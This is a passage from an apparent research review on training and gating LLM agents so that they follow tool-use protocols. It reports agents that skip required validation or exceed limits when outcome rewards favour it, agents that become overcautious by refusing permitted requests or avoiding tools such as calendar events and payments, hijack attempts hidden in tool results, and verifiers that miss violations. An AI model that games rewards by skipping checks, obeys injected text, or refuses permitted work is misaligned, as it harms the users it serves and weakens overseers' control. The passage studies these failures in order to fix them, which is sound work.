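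A capable model may gain less from checking because it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a `validate` call uses a tenth of the resources of a `simulate` call, and a compliant run simulates only the designs that pass validation. If 30% of a small model's circuit designs are invalid, a compliant run uses 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 simulations' worth of resources per design, 20% less than simulating every design without validation. If only 5% of a larger model's designs are invalid, a compliant run uses 0.1 + 0.95 = 1.05, or 5% more. With fixed resources, the small model could therefore test more designs by validating first, while the larger model would test fewer, so an outcome reward would favor validation only in the small model.

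A capable model may also be able to do well without one of the protocol's steps. *Simplicity is Enough* tested this with agents that improve prompts. Their protocol tells them to study the worst failures before each revision, and the experiment removed the tools for doing so. The HotpotQA score fell only from 68.2% to 66.8% with GPT-5 as the agent, but from 68.5% to 39.3% with GPT-4.1 Mini, about the same as the original prompt's score. If the agents had been free to skip the analysis, a reward for results on this benchmark would have done little to reinforce it in GPT-5.

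GPT-5's advantage did not carry over to less familiar work. On a meeting-scheduling task, its score fell from 71.1% to 36.1% without the analysis tools, below the 51.4% it scored with the original prompt. An agent that learned on familiar tasks that a step was unnecessary could therefore get much worse results by skipping it elsewhere. Elkoussy and Perez found a similar risk when models answered questions about obscure code without reading it.

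On the other hand, a capable model should be better at keeping track of a procedure. In the circuit example, an agent that changes c4 after c4 has passed validation needs to remember that the pass no longer applies. Mouseli and Moayedi tested a similar situation by locking a file after the agent had noted that it was unlocked. Qwen3-8B tried to move the file in 31 of 75 cases without reasoning and in 21 with reasoning, so even a model that usually obeys the rule can act on an outdated note.

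Finding a compliant way to do a task can be harder than carrying it out. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Spark 1.2 a known safe route through each case, the share of runs completed within the rules rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark. A model that plans better could find more of these routes by itself, and would then have less need to break a rule.

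The effect of model size should therefore depend on what the protocol requires. Outcome training is more likely to make a large model than a small one drop an easy check that seldom finds a fault. But a large model should follow a long procedure more faithfully when the agent cannot succeed without it. None of these studies tests both predictions on the same models.

### What a matched training comparison would need

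Shen leaves open whether the violations he produced in a 4-billion-parameter model would become more or less common in a larger one. Testing this would require training several sizes of one model family on the same tasks, with the same reward and number of updates. The models should also skip validation about equally often at the start. If a small model skips it in 5% of runs, about a third of its GRPO groups of eight contain at least one skip to learn from, compared with about 83% for a larger model that starts at 20%. The larger model would probably learn the shortcut faster, but because it started with more skips, not because of its size. Fine-tuning the models on demonstrations until they all skip validation equally often would remove this difference.

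The experiment also needs to control for how much each model gains by skipping. A larger model may gain more from five extra simulations because it chooses better designs, so the same task can give it a stronger incentive to skip. The experimenter could use one set of identical tasks and another with budgets adjusted so that models of every size gain the same amount by skipping. If the larger model skipped more only on the identical tasks, its larger gain would be the likely cause. If it also skipped more on the adjusted tasks, something else about its size would have to be responsible.

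The experimenter should give all the models the same reasoning setting and test them before and after training on the same unseen tasks. The results should include the violation rate over all runs, the share of successful runs that break a rule, and the quality of compliant and non-compliant runs at each level of difficulty. Changes in the violation rate can be misleading to compare when the starting rates differ. A rise from 2% to 12% and a rise from 50% to 60% are both 10 points, but the odds of a violation grow almost sevenfold in the first case and by half in the second.

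Training three model sizes on two sets of tasks, with five runs of each combination, would take 30 runs. The smaller models need little compute, and the largest would probably account for most of the total. Mahmoud and colleagues used 32 high-end GPUs for about four days to train their 32-billion-parameter model once.

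## Whether agents can be made to comply without losing quality

Complying with a protocol can lower the quality of an agent's results in two ways. Sometimes the protocol itself limits the result. In the circuit example, an agent that validates every design can simulate only five designs instead of ten, and no training method can change that. An agent can also lose quality unnecessarily, for example by avoiding a tool altogether or getting stuck after a gate refuses a call. Developers can try to prevent this second kind of loss by changing the reward, training the agent on examples of violations, or checking its calls during the run.

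### Rewarding the outcome and penalising the path

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, keep the outcome reward and add a separate signal for individual actions. A program checks each action against fixed rules, looking only at the action and the state of the task just before it. The signal for action $t$ is

$$p_t = \begin{cases} -\lambda & \text{if the action breaks a rule} \\ +\beta & \text{if it completes a required step} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

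The penalty applies only to the text of the offending call, so a run with a good result can still earn credit while the call that skipped a check becomes less likely. Li and Shi normalise the outcome reward and the action signal separately before combining them, so that neither outweighs the other. They add a few scripted demonstrations of compliance at the start, and phase out the action signal once the agent complies reliably.

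The experiments used system-administration and customer-service tasks. The rules included verifying a precondition before acting, reading a record before changing it, and not immediately repeating a request that the system had refused. Agents trained with the outcome reward alone solved the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every run. Adding the action signal raised the share of violation-free runs from near zero to about 100% without reducing task success, in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The agents took about as many actions as before, so they weren't complying by doing less.

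Li and Shi deliberately chose rules that don't affect whether the agent solves the task, so their agents gave up little by complying. Shen's agents, by contrast, did more work when they exceeded their limits. Li and Shi's experiment shows that training can remove violations that gain the agent nothing, which is easier than removing violations that help it. Sometimes compliance and quality don't conflict, as when Elkoussy and Perez trained a model on procedures that led to the right answer.

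Li and Shi also trained a model with 4 billion parameters on TerminalBench, where the agent types commands into a real computer system. Violations such as destructive file deletion fell from 3.71 per run to 0.66, and productive commands rose from about 4 to about 13. Task success was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference well within the variation between training runs. But both agents failed about nine times in ten, so this test provides little evidence about whether compliance would lower a capable agent's success rate.

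### When a penalty cancels out

A penalty $\lambda$ that every run in a GRPO group pays cancels out of each run's advantage:

$$A_i' = \frac{(r_i - \lambda) - (\mathrm{mean}(r) - \lambda)}{\mathrm{std}(r)} = A_i$$

Suppose four circuit runs all bypass validation, and two earn 0.90 and two earn 0.70. Their advantages are +1 and −1, respectively. Subtracting a penalty of 0.30, or even 300, from each reward leaves these advantages unchanged, so the update still reinforces the two higher-scoring runs, including their bypasses.

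Counting violations helps if the runs differ in how many they contain. Suppose four runs all succeed and earn 1, but skip 5, 5, 3 and 2 checks. The same penalty for any number of violations gives all four the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from them. A penalty of 0.1 per skipped check gives them 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, and the advantages become −0.96, −0.96, +0.58 and +1.35. The agent then learns to skip fewer checks, even though no run was compliant.

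Li and Shi describe this in terms of variance. If a run's reward is its outcome $O$ plus $\beta$ times a score $\Phi$ for its steps, the variance within a group is

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O,\Phi)$$

When all the runs succeed or all fail, the first and last terms are zero, and the agent can learn only from differences in the steps. If the steps are also equally good in every run, the agent learns nothing.

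In one task, the agent had to write to a protected file. It first had to read an access-control file and request permission, and if it did neither, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even when its instructions included the rule. Every method that relied on reward alone ended with zero success, because no run contained the step that would have earned the reward. Adding one demonstration, which a program generated from the rules, raised success on unseen tasks to 100%. A few demonstrations may therefore help more than any penalty when an agent never makes the required checks.

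### The agent that does nothing

When the only training signal is a penalty for breaking rules, an agent earns the best possible score by doing nothing. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. They produced it by training a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems, with a penalty for each faulty proof step and no reward for finishing a proof. The success rate fell to essentially zero in all three training runs. Adding a credit for progress rescued only one of three runs.

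An outcome reward keeps a penalized agent from learning not to act only if the agent succeeds often enough. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and each violation subtracts 0.05. An agent that succeeds in 10% of runs and commits four violations per run averages 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10, so it would do better by not acting. If it succeeded in 60% of runs with the same violations, it would average +0.40. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) also warns that strong penalties on tool use early in training can produce agents that avoid tools. A trainer might need to teach the task first or start with a small penalty, although Shen's results show that waiting too long to penalize violations can let them become a habit.

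Li and Shi give four rules for designing a penalty.

| Rule | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Penalise specific actions that a program can check, never a lack of progress | The agent avoids unproductive steps by taking no steps |
| Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act | Doing nothing earns the best score |
| Give credit for the required step as well as a penalty for skipping it | The agent learns what to avoid but not what to do instead |
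| Make sure some early runs comply, and choose a target that is hard to game | The agent never tries the required step, or learns to exploit a judge's mistakes |

A skipped validation satisfies the rule about specific actions, because the program can penalise the simulate call that should have come later.

The method did worse on airline tasks from τ-bench. General rules, such as confirming before making a change, led the agent to stop making the risky calls that many tasks required. Rules taken from the airline's own policy avoided this problem, but on average they never beat the outcome reward alone. In one comparison, the agent's task reward rose from 0.09 to 0.50 with outcome-only training and from 0.10 to 0.35 with the policy rules. Li and Shi explain that the rules don't help with the hard part of these tasks, which is working out which permitted change the customer wants.

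Another experiment replaced the coded rules with a judge that used the same model as the agent. On a customer-service task, the judge caught every violation and wrongly flagged only about 6% of clean actions, but agents trained on its verdicts still committed 0.94 violations per run and never succeeded. Training with the coded rule did better, with 0.38 violations per run and an average success rate of 33%, but it did not reliably produce a useful agent either. The standard deviation of 47 points suggests that one of the three training runs succeeded completely and the other two failed.

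### How to combine the parts of a reward

Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, trained an assistant for investment advisers, which looks up portfolios, funds and market data through about 20 tools. The reward for a run is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{efficient}} + R_{\text{comply}}$$

The first three parts range from 0 to 1, and the last is −10 if the run breaches a regulation and 0 otherwise. Correctness is itself a product:

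$$R_{\text{correct}} = S_{\text{name}} \times S_{\text{coverage}} \times S_{\text{accuracy}}$$

$S_{\text{name}}$ is 0 if the agent invents a tool and 1 otherwise, $S_{\text{coverage}}$ is the share of required tools that the agent calls, and $S_{\text{accuracy}}$ measures whether its arguments are right. The three scores are multiplied, so the agent can't offset a serious mistake on one with high scores on the others. An otherwise perfect run that calls only one of two required tools scores 0.5, while averaging would give it 0.83. An otherwise perfect run that invents a tool scores 0 instead of 0.67.

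Liu compared multiplying the parts of the reward with adding them, keeping the rest of the GRPO training the same. With multiplication, the agent completed 88% of tasks and made errors in 15% of its tool calls. With addition, it completed 80% of tasks and made errors in 22% of its calls. Better enforcement of correct tool use therefore came with better results. But the efficiency term could discourage validation, because it reduces the reward for every step beyond the length of a reference solution. If the reference solution leaves out required checks, the agent will lose reward for making them.

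Larger models completed more tasks after the full training.

| Model | Tasks completed | Tool errors | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | 20.5% | 1.1 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.0% | 14.0% | 1.6 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.5% | 12.2% | 3.8 s |

Liu gives no regulatory violations by size, so these figures don't show whether the larger models complied better.

According to the abstract, violations fell from 12% to 0.8% in deployment, but the results section gives the same two figures for an internal benchmark of 500 queries, and the table of deployment results has no violation rate. The 12% is also the rate for the older system that the agent replaced, not for the same model before training. Most violations were statements the assistant made to advisers, such as guarantees of a return, rather than skipped checks.

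The penalty of 10 probably accounts for little of the fall in violations. An agent trained with a simple success-or-failure reward had a violation rate of 6.5%, compared with 6.2% for an agent trained with the penalty and the added correctness score, a difference of one or two queries. Liu credits most of the improvement to a later stage of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Compliance officers produced the 2,038 pairs by choosing between answers.

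One example shows why the DPO stage helped. An adviser asked whether a client had made any large recent redemptions (withdrawals from an investment). After GRPO, the assistant correctly reported a $500,000 withdrawal, but added that the client might be losing confidence in the market and recommended monitoring her emotional state. The answer passed the keyword check because it neither guaranteed a return nor recommended a stock, but it still broke the policy by drawing an unsupported conclusion about the client. After DPO, the assistant reported only the withdrawal.

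DPO also made the assistant too cautious at first, and it refused 8% of requests it should have answered. Liu reduced this to 1.5% by adding about 300 pairs in which the helpful answer was preferred to an overcautious one, and by keeping the model closer to its starting point.

Liu found that a penalty of 5 points was too small and that 20 was no better than 10. Yet a perfect answer scores 3 points, so a penalty of 5 already puts every detected breach below every compliant answer. The smaller penalty may have failed because the checker missed some breaches, which would raise the penalty needed to deter them.

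A large penalty for breaking a rule can make GRPO worse at distinguishing between good and mediocre answers that comply. Suppose four answers in a group of eight get a reward of 3 and four get 2, giving advantages of +1 and −1. If one of the weaker answers also breaks a rule, the penalty lowers its reward to −8. The advantages become +0.50 for the good answers, +0.21 for the other three weaker ones and −2.62 for the one that broke the rule. Training then reinforces those three weaker answers, which it would otherwise have discouraged.

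Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, address this by normalising each part of the reward before combining them. If $Z_R$ is the normalised task reward and $Z_k$ the normalised violation score for rule $k$, the advantage is

$$A = \lambda_R Z_R - \sum_k \lambda_k Z_k$$

Good and weak answers then keep their relative standing on the task, however large the violation. The trainer sets a target rate for each type of violation, such as 1%. The method raises the penalty weight $\lambda_k$ when violations exceed the target and lowers it when they fall below, so the trainer doesn't need to know in advance how much an agent gains by breaking a rule.

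Girgis and colleagues tested several methods on a simulated driving benchmark. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Training | Stayed on the drivable area | Progress along the route | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Any serious violation makes the reward zero | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| Adjustable penalties, combined before normalising | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 |
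| Adjustable penalties, normalised separately | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 |

Multiplying the whole reward by zero after a violation gave worse results than adjustable penalties. Girgis and colleagues explain that the agent can't learn to reduce its violations gradually when one violation is penalized as much as several. This doesn't contradict Liu's result, because Liu multiplied only the parts of the correctness score and subtracted the compliance penalty separately. In the driving results, the agent that complied best made the least progress, but the overall score rose because the benchmark gives a lot of weight to safe driving.

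### Turning a gate's refusals into training examples

Yu trains an agent using a gate's decisions to block bad tool calls, information that is normally discarded. The gate comes from *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles a written policy into rules that allow or block each call in microseconds, without a language model. Yu ran an agent many times on the same tasks with the gate off, then replayed every run through the gate to find the calls it would have blocked.

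Yu first fine-tuned the model on its own runs that succeeded without a violation, then used DPO on 113 pairs of runs. Each pair had a preferred run that succeeded within the rules and a rejected run that contained a violation. Yu cut off the rejected run just after the turn with the first refused call, so that the model could learn what had gone wrong. The method needs no human labels or stronger teacher model.

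Yu tested Qwen3-8B on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks where the tool results contain hidden text meant to hijack the agent. On tasks kept out of training, the share of runs with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3%, and successful attacks fell from 12.4% to 0.5%. Task success, pooled over the three kinds of work, rose slightly from 35.5% to 39.9%.

To test whether the refusals mattered, Yu trained other copies with the same preferred runs but different rejected ones.

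| Rejected runs used in training | Share with a violation | Violating runs after training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 37.2% | 35.5% |
| None (first stage only) | – | 28.8% | 40.2% |
| Failures without a violation | 0% | 31.9% | 41.0% |
| Runs in which the attack succeeded | 54% | 22.0% | 40.2% |
| Any failures | 55% | 20.2% | 45.1% |
| Runs with a refused call | 100% | 10.3% | 39.9% |

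Training on failures without violations did not improve on the first stage, so DPO alone doesn't explain the effect. The more violations the rejected runs contained, the better the agent complied. Cutting the rejected run at the refused call may have helped too. In one training run, cutting at a random turn left 16.9% of runs with a violation, compared with 9.2% when cutting at the refused call. The true difference could be close to zero.

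The copy trained on any failures completed 45.1% of tasks, about five points more than the most compliant copy. So the refusals did not lower task success below the original model's, but they may have prevented some improvement.

Some of the training's effect also transferred to tasks and attacks it had not covered. When Yu trained a copy only on banking and travel, violations on office tasks fell from 34.8% to 16.7%. Under a form of attack absent from training, violations fell from 37.7% to 11.0%. With only 28 pairs, they fell from 29.5% after the first stage to 17.3%.

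### The loss on travel tasks

Success on travel tasks fell from 33.3% to 16.7%, a large loss that isn't visible in the pooled figures. The original model completed 64.3% of the travel runs that required it to change something, and the trained model completed none. These runs came from two tasks that both required creating a calendar event, which the trained model had stopped doing. In banking, its permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. Some of the improvement in compliance therefore came from avoiding tools, as in the inaction trap.

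Yu also compared 41 pairs of situations in which the same tool call was permitted with one target and forbidden with another. The original model made the forbidden call in 56.1% of cases and the trained model in none. The trained model made the permitted call slightly more often than before (24.4% compared with 19.5%), but all ten of those calls were payments or emails. It had learned to distinguish permitted from forbidden targets for those tools, but it never booked a hotel or created a calendar event, even when the rules allowed it.

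One of the two conditions Yu draws from these results is that success must not already imply compliance. It nearly did on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, where 95% to 99% of successful runs were compliant. On those tasks, DPO produced an agent that made no changes in 60 simulated conversations but passed 31.7% of them, because some tasks require no change.

The other condition is that the agent must see each guarded action in both permitted and forbidden situations. If every example of a payment is a violation, the agent can't tell whether the rule forbids those particular payments or all payments. Meeting this condition may not be enough. When Yu limited the number of forbidden examples for each tool, overall success rose to 43.9%, but success in travel stayed at 16.7%.

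The gate was also wrong in some cases. It blocked a calendar event that a user had asked for because it did not recognise the user's wording as a request. Yu recommends replaying the original model's runs through the gate before training and checking that it doesn't block any change a user requested. Otherwise, the agent will learn the gate's mistakes along with the policy.

The loss of quality may also depend on the model. Yu repeated the experiment with a newer model, Qwen3-4B, and violations fell by almost the same amount, from 37.3% to 10.2%, but task success fell from 48.6% to 38.0%. The first stage alone raised task success to 52.5% but reduced violations only to 31.4%, so the trainer had to choose between higher task success and fewer violations.

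After training, the gate intervened in 8.8% of Qwen3-8B's runs instead of 39.2%, but the drop in task success from turning it on did not shrink. The gate reduced the original model's success from 35.5% to 32.2%, and the trained model's from 40.0% to 36.0%. Training raised success enough to offset this drop, so the trained model with the gate did about as well as the original model without it.

### What checking during the run costs

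*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how checking an agent's tool calls affected its performance on τ-bench, using 2,970 runs by two models. Without checking, the agent's calls ran immediately. With checking, the same model also planned each step and then judged each call against the written policy. The agent could revise a rejected call up to three times in a turn, after which the system let the last version through. The table shows the share of airline tasks completed as the runs got longer.

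| Model | Checking | Within 5 turns | Within 10 | Within 15 | By the end | Completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | No | 16.0% | 22.7% | 22.7% | 22.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Yes | 9.3% | 20.7% | 22.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | No | 2.7% | 14.7% | 22.0% | 28.7% | 0.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | Yes | 3.3% | 14.0% | 20.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |

Checking slowed GPT-OSS-20B down at first, but the model had caught up by the end. For GLM-4-9B, the gap in task success widened from 0.7 points at 10 turns to 3.4 points at the end, although a difference that small could be chance. Longer runs therefore don't consistently change how much checking lowers task success. In a separate test on shop tasks, success rose from 3.2% to 5.2% when the limit increased from 15 to 30 turns, and raising it to 80 made no further difference.

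The effect on computation was clearer, with checked runs using 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as unchecked runs. Checking raised the number of airline runs that GLM-4-9B completed within the rules only from 1 to about 7 of 150.

Sah and colleagues conclude that the checker is good at finding violations and the agents are bad at recovering from a refusal. They report that on shop tasks, the checker intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant calls. But total success hardly changed (21.2% without checking and 21.5% with it), and it should have dropped if agents usually failed after a refusal. Almost all of those successes still broke a rule. These results fit better with a checker that missed many of the violations the final audit counted. The audit most often found details that the model had invented instead of looking up, and a language model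 that reads only text may have trouble spotting these.

Success fell further when refusals occurred alongside tool errors. Across all checked runs, 21.3% of those with neither refusals nor tool errors succeeded, compared with 18.7% of those with only refusals and 7.7% of those with both. Harder tasks probably produce more of both, so the refusals may not explain the whole difference.

A gate with fixed rules can do much better. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a logic solver to check each tool call while the model is writing it. If the call would break a rule, the model has to write a different call. With this check, all the runs complied with the formal rules. The table gives the results on τ-bench's shop tasks.

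| Model | Complied without the gate | Completed within the rules, no gate | Completed within the rules, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |

These figures count a task as completed only if the agent complied, so some of the gain comes from counting rule-breaking runs as failures. Without the gate, Claude broke a rule in 7.0% of runs. If all of those runs had completed the task, its total success rate would have been 83.5%, higher than with the gate. The gate produced more compliant results, but it may have reduced the total number of completed tasks.

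The gate made Qwen3-32B's runs 44% slower. A language-model guard that Kamath and colleagues tested for comparison slowed them slightly more. With that guard, the model completed only 9.6% of shop tasks within the rules, fewer than with no guard. A large part of the tax that Sah and colleagues measured may therefore come from using a language model as the checker. However, *StepGuard* (2026) reports that a language model trained specifically as a guard took only about 0.6 seconds per call, or 7% of the total time on AgentDojo tasks.

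Enforcing fixed rules can still lower task success. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate that runs only the calls its rules allow, which cut violations on τ²-bench from 2.0% to zero. When the agent received the reason for each blocked call, success rose by 2.4 points on airline tasks and 2.5 on telecom tasks but fell by 7.9 on shop tasks. Without the reasons, success fell by 8.6 points on shop tasks and changed by less than 1 point on the other two. Explaining blocked calls seems to help a little, but developers still need to measure the effect on success separately for each kind of task.

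### Choosing between training and enforcement

A gate is the better choice when a program can recognise a violation before it happens and a single violation could do serious harm. Training can't guarantee compliance as a gate can. Yu's trained agent still broke a rule in about one in ten runs under attack. A check such as verifying a customer's identity before a refund therefore belongs in the software, even if the agent almost always remembers it.

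Training is more useful for rules that code can't express well, such as not drawing unsupported conclusions about a client. It also suits common but minor violations, where blocking every one would interrupt the agent too often. The reward should still include the outcome, and the trainer should count how often the agent uses each guarded tool correctly. If violations and permitted uses both fall to zero, the agent has learned to avoid the tool.

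Using both a gate and training makes sense when refusals leave the agent with fewer useful calls. Suppose the circuit protocol has a gate, and refused calls count towards the limit of ten. An agent that always tries to simulate first needs three calls per design: one that the gate refuses, one to validate and one to simulate. It can test only three designs, and in the earlier example the best of the first three scores 66. An agent trained to validate first needs two calls per design, so it tests five and reaches 71. The gate guarantees compliance in both cases, and the training recovers five points of quality. Only a change to the protocol could recover the other seven points needed to match the direct run's 78.

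Leaving the gate on during outcome-only training might teach the agent to validate, with no separate penalty for skipping validation. Skipping it would no longer increase reward, and refused calls would waste part of the budget, so runs that validated first would tend to score higher. Thaman's hardened environment similarly reduced exploits without lowering success, but it did not involve retraining the models. None of these studies trained an agent with the gate on and then tested it with the gate off, so it is unclear whether the agent would keep validating.
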